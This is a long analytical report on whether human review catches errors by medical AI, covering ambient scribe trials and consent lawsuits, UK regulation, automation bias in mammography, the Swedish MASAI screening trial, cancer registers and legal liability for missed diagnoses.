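The main arguments for scribes are that they save time and reduce burnout, and researchers have tested both claims in randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at UCLA to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another scribe called Nabla, or write notes as usual. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, and mainly measured how long physicians spent writing each note, using computer logs.

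EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports that the AI scribe Nabla saved 23 seconds per note compared with the control group, and DAX saved 5, a difference that could easily be chance. Nabla would save a doctor who sees 20 patients a day less than eight minutes daily. An extra half-minute of checking per note would cancel that saving, so a hospital that buys a scribe to save time has a reason not to ask for more careful checking.

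*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that doctors' scores on a well-being questionnaire improved by 2.83 points with DAX and 2.69 with Nabla. Doctors using DAX also scored 39.9 points lower on a mental workload scale, but the uncertainty range was 7.9 to 71.9, so the benefit could have been slight or large. These doctors knew they had the scribe, which may have influenced their answers. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, the scribes also made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct.

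A second trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start using a tool at different times until everyone has it. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. Exhaustion also fell, and note quality did not decline. How reassuring the quality result is depends on how the researchers judged quality. A rater who sees only the finished note can judge whether it is clear and complete, but can't tell whether the doctor said "stop" or "continue".

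Larger studies without randomisation found similar savings. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* describes a comparison of 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not. In an eight-hour day, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes on the record system overall, so they may have spent a little of the saved time on other tasks there. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

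Claims that AI scribes reduce burnout can sound much stronger than the evidence for them. At six US health systems, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, according to *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*. The study had no comparison group, and the tool's novelty could explain part of the change after only 30 days. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that pooled many studies, reports low certainty in the time savings, and its combined estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving to a loss of time.

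Even a modest reduction in doctors' exhaustion is worthwhile, and less tired doctors may check drafts more carefully. But these trials mostly measured what scribes do for doctors. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says that longer studies at several institutions are still needed to measure the effect on patients' care.

### Whether signing is oversight

Clinicians who check a scribe's draft can compare it with their own memory of the visit, a big advantage over a radiologist who doubts an AI flag and may have no second source to consult. That memory fades if they leave the notes until the evening, after seeing another 15 patients. Chen and colleagues also point to early evidence that people who write with the help of a language model remember less of the text.

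As an illustration, Lee describes a doctor who signs a draft after five seconds, between patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of review in a simulation. They gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and planted errors in some of the drafts. The doctors missed many of the errors and sent some of the faulty drafts unchanged.

Doctors might take more care with real patients, whose histories they know and whom they could harm. But people in an experiment know that someone will examine their work, and they have no patients waiting. Real errors may also be rarer than planted ones and so harder to catch, because someone who has read 50 good drafts has little reason to expect a problem in the next. The simulation can't measure the error rate in ordinary clinics, but it shows that a doctor's approval is weak evidence that a message is correct.

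Studies of how clinicians use these drafts offer some reassurance that they do not send everything the software produces. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In trials at working clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time.

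The number of words a doctor changes in a draft doesn't measure whether the doctor found its errors. A doctor can rewrite much of a reply to make it shorter and friendlier but leave in advice that conflicts with the patient's other medicines. If a doctor reads a perfect draft closely and changes nothing, the count is the same as if nobody had reviewed it.

The most important errors may be the hardest to see from the draft alone. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and built a tool that compares AI drafts with replies from health professionals. They tested six language models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that drafts often missed clinical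 context and could add to doctors' editing work. A doctor would have to know about last month's kidney test or open the chart to notice that a draft had ignored it, and opening the chart takes up time that the draft was meant to save.

Danielle Bitterman, a researcher quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, calls human review essential but says "it isn't a single solution", because clinicians who come to rely on AI drafts could miss harmful errors. Review can also affect what the law requires patients to be told. California, for instance, doesn't require providers to disclose that AI wrote a message if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

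Hospitals could learn more from their audit logs. If a system stores the original draft, the signed version and the time between them, a safety team can find clinicians who sign long notes within seconds and never change anything. A long gap would be weak evidence of careful review, since the doctor may have been doing something else. Comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits would be a better test, but only if the hospital has kept the recordings.

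### Consent and the recording

A note can also falsely state that a patient agreed to be recorded. In late November 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a large provider in San Diego, alleging that one of its clinics had recorded his appointment that July with a scribe called Abridge, without his consent. He found out by reading his notes from the visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The suit also alleges that Sharp falsely documented that patients had agreed to the recording (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

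California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. The claims against Sharp are unproven, and it told reporters that it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. In April 2026, patients brought a similar case, also over Abridge, against two other Californian providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to TechTarget.

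If the allegation about consent is true, the false statement in the chart may not have been deliberate. A template could add a sentence about consent to every note, or a busy clinician could leave it in out of habit, whether or not anyone had asked the patient. Saucedo learned of the recording from his chart, but only after the appointment, when he could no longer refuse. His lawsuit can't show how most patients would react to such a discovery.

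English rules are less strict about consent. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows staff to rely on implied consent, without a patient's explicit agreement. They must still tell the patient about the scribe at the start of the session, and must not use it if the patient objects. NHS England also recommends labelling letters and summaries, and suggests a sentence saying that a scribe helped write the text and the responsible professional has reviewed it.

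Later readers would know from the label that the text began as an AI draft, so someone puzzled by "Continue tacrolimus" would have a reason to ask about it. But the second half of the label has the same weakness as an automatic statement of consent. If the software adds the label to every letter, it will appear even on letters that nobody read.

NHS England says an organisation can delete the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed off the summary. It suggests telling patients that both will be deleted after the clinician has checked the notes. Deleting them makes sense because a recording captures everything said in the room, including remarks about relatives and things the patient would never want in a chart, and each stored copy adds to the risk of theft or misuse.

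Deleting the recording also removes the only independent evidence of what people said. Patients in England have a right to ask for recordings that an organisation still holds, and to ask for corrections to their records. But when the hospital deletes the recording as soon as the clinician signs, a patient who disputes the note has only their own memory to set against a signed document. The safety team can't tell an accurate note from one that is well written but wrong, and if clinicians sign carelessly, it has no recording to show that.

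NHS England allows organisations to keep recordings for longer to monitor a scribe's safety and accuracy. A hospital could keep a random sample for, say, three months, and have trained staff compare each recording with its signed note. If 5% of notes contained serious errors, a sample of 400 recordings would let the hospital estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points. This would expose far fewer conversations than keeping every recording, but the hospital would have to pay people to listen, change its promise to patients and tell them that it might keep the recording.

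### Britain's rules and safety investigation

On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, explained which AI scribes fall under its rules. According to MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), this depends on the product's intended purpose, as described in the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. The table summarises most of the agency's nine examples.

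| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Arranges details from the consultation into medication or problem lists for a clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the consultation and existing records for a clinician to review | No |
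| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments alongside the summary | Yes |
| Saves the transcript and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

Manufacturers can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer if they make medical claims elsewhere. But two AI scribes that work identically can have different legal status if their makers advertise them differently. In Britain, a scribe that changed "stop" to "continue" would probably not be a medical device if its maker sold it only to write summaries.

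The Royal College of Physicians, which represents hospital doctors, objects to this line. Its *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a scribe does more than transcribe, because it judges which information is important enough to keep, and this can influence a diagnosis. The college also expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that doctors will have to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

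Previously, a supplier had to register its scribe as a Class I medical device to join NHS England's list of suppliers. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes the MHRA guidance as a clarification of existing law, which is consistent with the old requirement because the NHS had asked for more than the law required. Class I is the lowest risk class, and outside certification starts only at the next class up, so the old requirement did little to test scribes before sale. The greater loss may be in oversight after sale, because the legal duty to carry out post-market surveillance and report serious incidents does not apply to makers of scribes that are not classed as medical devices.

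Some checks apply to every scribe. NHS safety standards require suppliers to assess the clinical risks of any digital product, and hospitals to do the same before they use it. NHS England also tells hospitals to collect data on a scribe's performance independently of the manufacturer. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA say hospital boards should ensure that staff review the output before relying on it, know how to report incidents, and understand automation bias. They also ask for contracts that let hospitals check performance when the supplier updates the AI model.

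The MHRA has a reasonable case for not regulating simple scribes as medical devices. Regulating every tool that types up a conversation would be costly, and a clinician is supposed to correct the text before it affects anyone. All of the MHRA's examples of tools that don't count as devices rely on that review. The simulation of patient messages suggests that the review is much less dependable than the MHRA assumes, although nobody has shown that registering scribes as devices would catch more errors.

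Incident reports have so far provided little help. Over one 12-month period ending in early May, the MHRA received only five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card system, according to a Health Service Journal story summarised by Patient Safety Learning. They covered incorrect information, problems saving files and concerns about consent. Experts told the journal they would have expected more reports, and that many providers did not know about the system or were too busy to use it. The UCSF figures also suggest that problems go unreported, since most doctors there never used the feedback box inside the app.

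The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, opened an inquiry into hospitals' use of AI scribes in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that hospitals are adopting scribes before their safety has been established, and that published work has concentrated on efficiency. HSSIB also doubts that current reporting routes can detect new risks. Its investigators will examine how scribes have harmed or could harm patients in adult acute hospitals, and who is accountable for the scribes' safety.

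HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. Meanwhile, NHS England is setting up national support for hospitals adopting scribes, starting with outpatient clinics, so many more clinicians will probably be signing AI-drafted notes by the time the findings appear.

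## Mammogram reading with AI: whether human review catches errors

Radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) can learn much more about their mistakes than doctors who sign AI-drafted notes, who rarely find out which notes were wrong. Most cancers that radiologists miss are eventually diagnosed and entered in a cancer register, so breast screening has produced some of the best evidence on whether people catch an AI's errors. That evidence seems at first to conflict. In experiments, radiologists often go along with wrong AI suggestions, but in a trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, they found more cancers with AI than without it.

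### Experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

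| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that it was surprising to see even highly experienced radiologists affected.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The table also exaggerates the harm done by wrong advice. Radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so part of each gap reflects the help they got from correct suggestions. For example, if very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice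 lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and correct advice raised it by 17.

In a newer experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten NHS screening readers as they read mammograms with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when reading without AI and 39% when reading with it, or about 10 of the 14 compared with five or six (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). With AI, they also looked at these images less closely, so some readers may never have seen the cancer.

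Experience may give more protection on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI wrongly flagged one, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers, although that figure is based on only 30 readings.

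Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second human reader who can see the first reader's opinion might therefore be swayed similarly. AI can also direct attention usefully. RSNA (2025) reports another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists were more accurate with AI support and focused more of their attention on suspicious areas.

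### Training, warnings and loss of skill

Hospitals often propose training staff to counter automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who, according to Sánchez, had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others.

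The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled. It can't show that the training was useless, because it had no comparison group of untrained doctors, who might have done much worse. Advice that is wrong in half of all cases is also unrealistic, though it is unclear which way this biases the result. Doctors might have noticed the frequent errors and become suspicious, or they might have received more wrong advice than they could catch.

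A follow-up by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more encouraging results. It gave 72 doctors ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored significantly higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. But the ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors were still partly relying on AI to decide when to doubt ChatGPT. The ratings would help least with errors that all the models make.

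Doctors who get used to AI may also become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network, with an uncertainty range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

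This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centres with higher detection rates at the start, and concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to look worse in the next three. The study also ended too soon to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

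If the loss is real, human review could become less effective the longer a hospital uses AI. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well doctors perform with the AI switched off, but acknowledges that nobody knows how often they would be needed or how large a drop they could detect.

### The Swedish screening trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could help decide which mammograms need both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

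In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The system also labelled roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall the women in this group for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to score 0.7% of examinations, which went through standard reading.

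The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, both on their worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 or above, the system also marked suspicious areas. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished a first reading and turned them on. A radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, and people always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman.

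Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines the two reports, and its interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

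| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

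In a large randomised trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI than without it, while doing 44% fewer readings. Almost the same number of healthy women had to come back for tests.

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers, and it did. There were 11 fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The cancer news site ecancer overstated this result when it reported that AI reduces diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%.

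AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives if they would have become dangerous later, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts) did not increase. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

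The trial also tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* points out. A US radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) adds that American mammograms typically have a single reader, so the comparison with double reading may not apply there. Non-randomised studies have found similar gains elsewhere. In a German study of 463,094 women, described in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

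### How both findings can be true

AI can help radiologists overall even if its mistakes badly mislead them, as long as those mistakes are rare enough. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist working alone finds 75% of cancers. With AI, the radiologist finds 85% of the cancers that the AI flags but only 40% of those it misses. If the AI misses 100 out of 1,000 cancers, the radiologist finds 805 with its help, compared with 750 alone. If the AI misses half of them, as it might in a test full of planted errors, the radiologist finds only 625. In this example, AI helps as long as it misses fewer than about 22% of cancers.

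Real systems seem to miss a smaller share of cancers than that, though the margin may be narrow. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of 447,676 screening examinations, estimated that AI missed a cancer in 0.02% to 0.12% of them, depending on the score used to flag an examination. These rates are far below the 14 missed cancers in Taib and colleagues' 60 mammograms, partly because few women at a screening have cancer. If six in every 1,000 do, the AI is missing between one cancer in 30 and one in five.

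False alarms are much more common. Even with the strictest cut-off in the review, AI wrongly flagged about 11% of examinations. Radiologists therefore get constant practice at rejecting flags but very little at finding cancers that the AI has missed. In MASAI, they recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the AI had put in the extra-high-risk group, although they were instructed to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. They clearly did not accept every flag, but it is harder to tell how well they resisted a reassuringly low score, which was the problem in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

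The Swedish researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", meaning that a high score should make radiologists more alert and a low score should make them less likely to recall healthy women. Radiologists' tendency to be swayed by AI may have caused both the errors in the experiments and some of the gains in the trial.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists using this AI did at least as well as pairs of radiologists without it. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial does not show how much the human review contributed. A hospital would need different evidence to know whether its reviewers catch the AI's errors.

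### Cancer registers as a form of oversight

The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that screening had missed by linking the women in the trial to a regional cancer register. A radiologist who clears a mammogram with a hidden cancer can't know that day that they missed it, but two years later the register contains the diagnosis, regardless of which hospital made it or whether anyone complained.

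This kind of oversight requires a record of which mammograms the AI scored, so that researchers can compare those women's outcomes with other women's. It doesn't depend on what the radiologist wrote in the clinical record about the AI. The trial had this record of AI use because it assigned each woman to a group. If a screening service switches everyone to AI at once, it loses the comparison group, and a change in interval cancers could be due to the AI, a new mammography machine or a change in which women attend. A service could keep a comparison group by having two radiologists read a small random share of mammograms without AI.

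Registers also make it possible to test new software on old images. Norwegian researchers compared two versions of the AI system used in MASAI on mammograms with known outcomes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. A screening service that saw only the first result might overestimate how much the update would reduce missed cancers.

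Radiologists can also review individual cases, though in many it is unclear whether screening should have caught the cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, they re-examined 46 interval cancers and judged that screening should have caught eight, that 19 had shown no sign at screening, and that the rest fell in between. The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in 11.

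The main weakness of registers is that they are slow. MASAI recruited its last participant in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026, by which time its software was no longer the latest version. A faulty update could affect many thousands of women before an increase in interval cancers showed up.

Recall rates can reveal some faults sooner. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016, which did not represent screening in 2023 well. After about two weeks, the AI was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and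 the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

A sudden rise in the number of mammograms an AI flags is easy to notice, but a rise in missed cancers may not be, because a fall in recalls can look like an improvement. The London study included only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, so a service of that size would have trouble detecting even a fairly large drop in sensitivity within a few months.

### When the AI is the better reader

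Some evidence suggests that human review can make the combined result worse. Kelly and colleagues also tested the Google system on past mammograms from 115,973 NHS patients. It caught 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It was slightly worse at clearing women without cancer, with a specificity of 94.3% compared with 95.2%. If reviewers overrule a more accurate system but can't tell when it is wrong, they will tend to replace correct answers with incorrect ones.

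A reviewer can still improve on a more accurate AI. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrules it in 10. If six of the reversals correct an error and four introduce one, 92 cases end up right. If only two correct an error and eight introduce one, the total falls to 84. When missed cancers and false alarms are equally bad, review helps if more than half of the reversals are correct.

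Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) examined such reversals in detail in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. In NHS breast screening, pairs of readers settle disagreements through arbitration. Using the records of 45,602 women, the researchers replaced the original second reader with Google's AI and had 22 readers arbitrate both the resulting disagreements and those between the original two readers. Google staff co-wrote both this study and the one by Kelly and colleagues.

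The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Most of these cancers had originally appeared between screenings (interval cancers) or at the next screening, three years later, so acting on the AI's flag might have led to earlier treatment. The AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% were still flagged afterward. Arbitration removed almost all of the AI's benefit in finding cancers earlier, and the final results were about as good as those of two human readers.

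But the arbitrators also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for every cancer they wrongly dismissed, so 96% of their reversals were correct by the simple count above. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary recalls one earlier diagnosis is worth, which can't be determined statistically. Recalled women face anxiety and more tests, sometimes including a biopsy. A delayed diagnosis can lead to harsher treatment or death, although some of these cancers may have been as treatable three years later.

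Some of the AI's correct flags were also less useful because they did not mark the right place. Independent experts had located the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and the AI had missed the location in 36 of these. It was reasonable for an arbitrator to dismiss a flag after finding nothing wrong in the marked area. The AI did not show how confident it was or examine earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could check when available. When asked afterwards how much they trusted the AI, 15 of 21 readers chose "somewhat", the second-lowest of five options.

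Similar doubts have arisen about doctors who work with language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial held in late 2023 in which some doctors had access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors with the model may have scored lower than GPT-4 alone because they asked it poor questions or dismissed good answers, but the trial did not test this. The cases also came with the relevant facts already gathered and clearly described, which is much of a doctor's work in a clinic. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the gap on written cases may well have widened.

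Supporters of human review reply that an AI can be better on average and still fail badly in unusual conditions. The Google system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, compared with 6.3% on the older model. It could not process the mammograms of 8.7% of the women in Warren and colleagues' study, for reasons such as breast implants. People are needed for these cases, and they may notice when the software starts flagging too many women. This argument is weaker for missed cancers, since the readers in Taib and colleagues' study missed more of them with the AI than without it.

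Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved, because a harmed patient can question a radiologist and a regulator can discipline one. But accountability doesn't require the radiologist to check every image. A named doctor could instead be responsible for choosing the software, setting its threshold and monitoring its results, which might describe the job more honestly than a signature on thousands of mammograms.

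The British polls found that patients want human review, which is another reason for it. People can reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in return for having a person decide. But they can only make that choice knowingly if they are told that review might lower accuracy, and the pollsters did not tell respondents that a reviewer might overrule a correct AI.

Hospitals can limit human review to some of the AI's flags. Warren and colleagues suggest sending women straight to further tests when the AI is very confident, so that arbitrators can concentrate on less certain cases. They also recommend telling readers afterwards which flags turned out to be cancer. Without that feedback, a reader who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row can't learn what the correct flags looked like.

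### What the trial shows about public trust

During MASAI, 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening declined to take part, about one in 600. The invitation letter mentioned the study, and text reminders linked to a website with details. Women who objected could say so at their appointment and have standard screening instead. An ethics authority had waived the need for written consent.

This is evidence of what women did, which polls can't provide. Very few refused AI-supported screening, even though refusing had almost no downside for them. Similarly, 43 women opted out of Kelly and colleagues' London study, which recorded 10,878 cases, although the AI in that study did not influence care.

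But the low number does not show that the other women trusted AI. Some probably never read the information, or read it and forgot. Others may have trusted the screening programme and given little thought to its software, which would fit the idea that trust in medical AI is largely trust in the institution that uses it. Women who skipped screening because they disliked the use of AI would not appear in the figures. Lund University points out that the examination is the same with or without AI, so nothing at the appointment would have prompted women to reconsider.

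The trial also could not compare trust between its two groups, because the women did not know which group they were in. This was good design for measuring cancer detection, since knowing could have affected their behaviour. A trust study would have to tell some women how their mammograms had been read, then check whether they felt differently and came back for the next round.

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, so researchers could compare attendance before and after each region's switch. Attendance would be a crude measure, because a woman may keep going to a service she doubts if she has no alternative. Interviewing women whose cancer appeared between screens would reveal more. In the AI group, some of them may have had only one radiologist read their mammogram because the software had given it a low score. Better results for the whole group might not reassure a woman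 who learned this after her diagnosis.

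## Missed diagnoses: who is blamed and what the record can show

A missed brain bleed may harm the patient within hours, whereas a missed breast cancer can take years to appear in a cancer register. Suppose a 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, so the patient first has a CT scan of the head. An AI tool flags a bleed, but the radiologist, who knows about the flag, reports no evidence of bleeding. The patient receives the drug, the bleed gets worse, and the patient is left with permanent brain damage.

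Researchers invented this case for mock jurors, but radiologists do miss bleeds that software finds. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 examinations, 176 of which showed a bleed. The AI tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist caught 16 of these, and only the software found the other eight. A retrospective comparison can't show how often radiologists reject a correct flag.

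### What the patient, the hospital and a court would need

The patient first needs to learn that the AI flagged the scan. The signed report may record only that the radiologist saw no bleed, and a hospital that strictly followed the American College of Radiology's advice might not have kept an AI output that the radiologist rejected. The patient also needs a plain explanation and the name of someone who can answer questions.

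Hospital reviewers need to know the order of events. From the report alone, they could not tell whether the flag appeared too late, the radiologist had only ten seconds to look, or the radiologist studied the marked area and mistook the bleed for a harmless calcium deposit. A late flag calls for a software repair, a rushed reading for more staff, and a misreading for training. Reviewers would also want to know how often the tool raises false alarms, because these can lead radiologists to discount its flags.

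A court has to decide whether the radiologist was careless and whether that carelessness caused the harm. Under the Bolam test, which English courts have used since 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. Under a later case, *Bolitho*, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Expert witnesses therefore need to know what the radiologist saw and why the radiologist rejected the flag. The patient must also prove that a correct report would probably have prevented the harm, so the times of the scan, the report and the injection matter too.

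Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. In *Keefe*, the Court of Appeal viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably because an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, expects that courts may treat AI cases similarly. It published its legal statement on harm caused by AI on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The barrister Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives two of the Taskforce's examples: a developer that should have made its system record certain inputs, and a professional who should have recorded a decision about whether an AI output was reliable.

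Courts don't always draw this inference. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) contrasts *Keefe* with a case in which the judge did not hold a missing call log against the defendant, because nobody had a duty to preserve it. Guidance that tells doctors to document their use of AI could therefore help a patient argue in court that a missing note should have existed, even if no regulator enforces the guidance.

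Mandagere adds that experts can sometimes fill a gap in the record by experiment. In the case of the missed bleed, they could rerun the scan through the software to see what it flagged, but only if someone had kept the scan and could still obtain the same version of the software.

### How mock jurors judged the radiologist

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two lawsuits against radiologists. One concerned a missed brain bleed, and the other a missed chest abnormality that led to delayed treatment and the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants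 learned its error rate.

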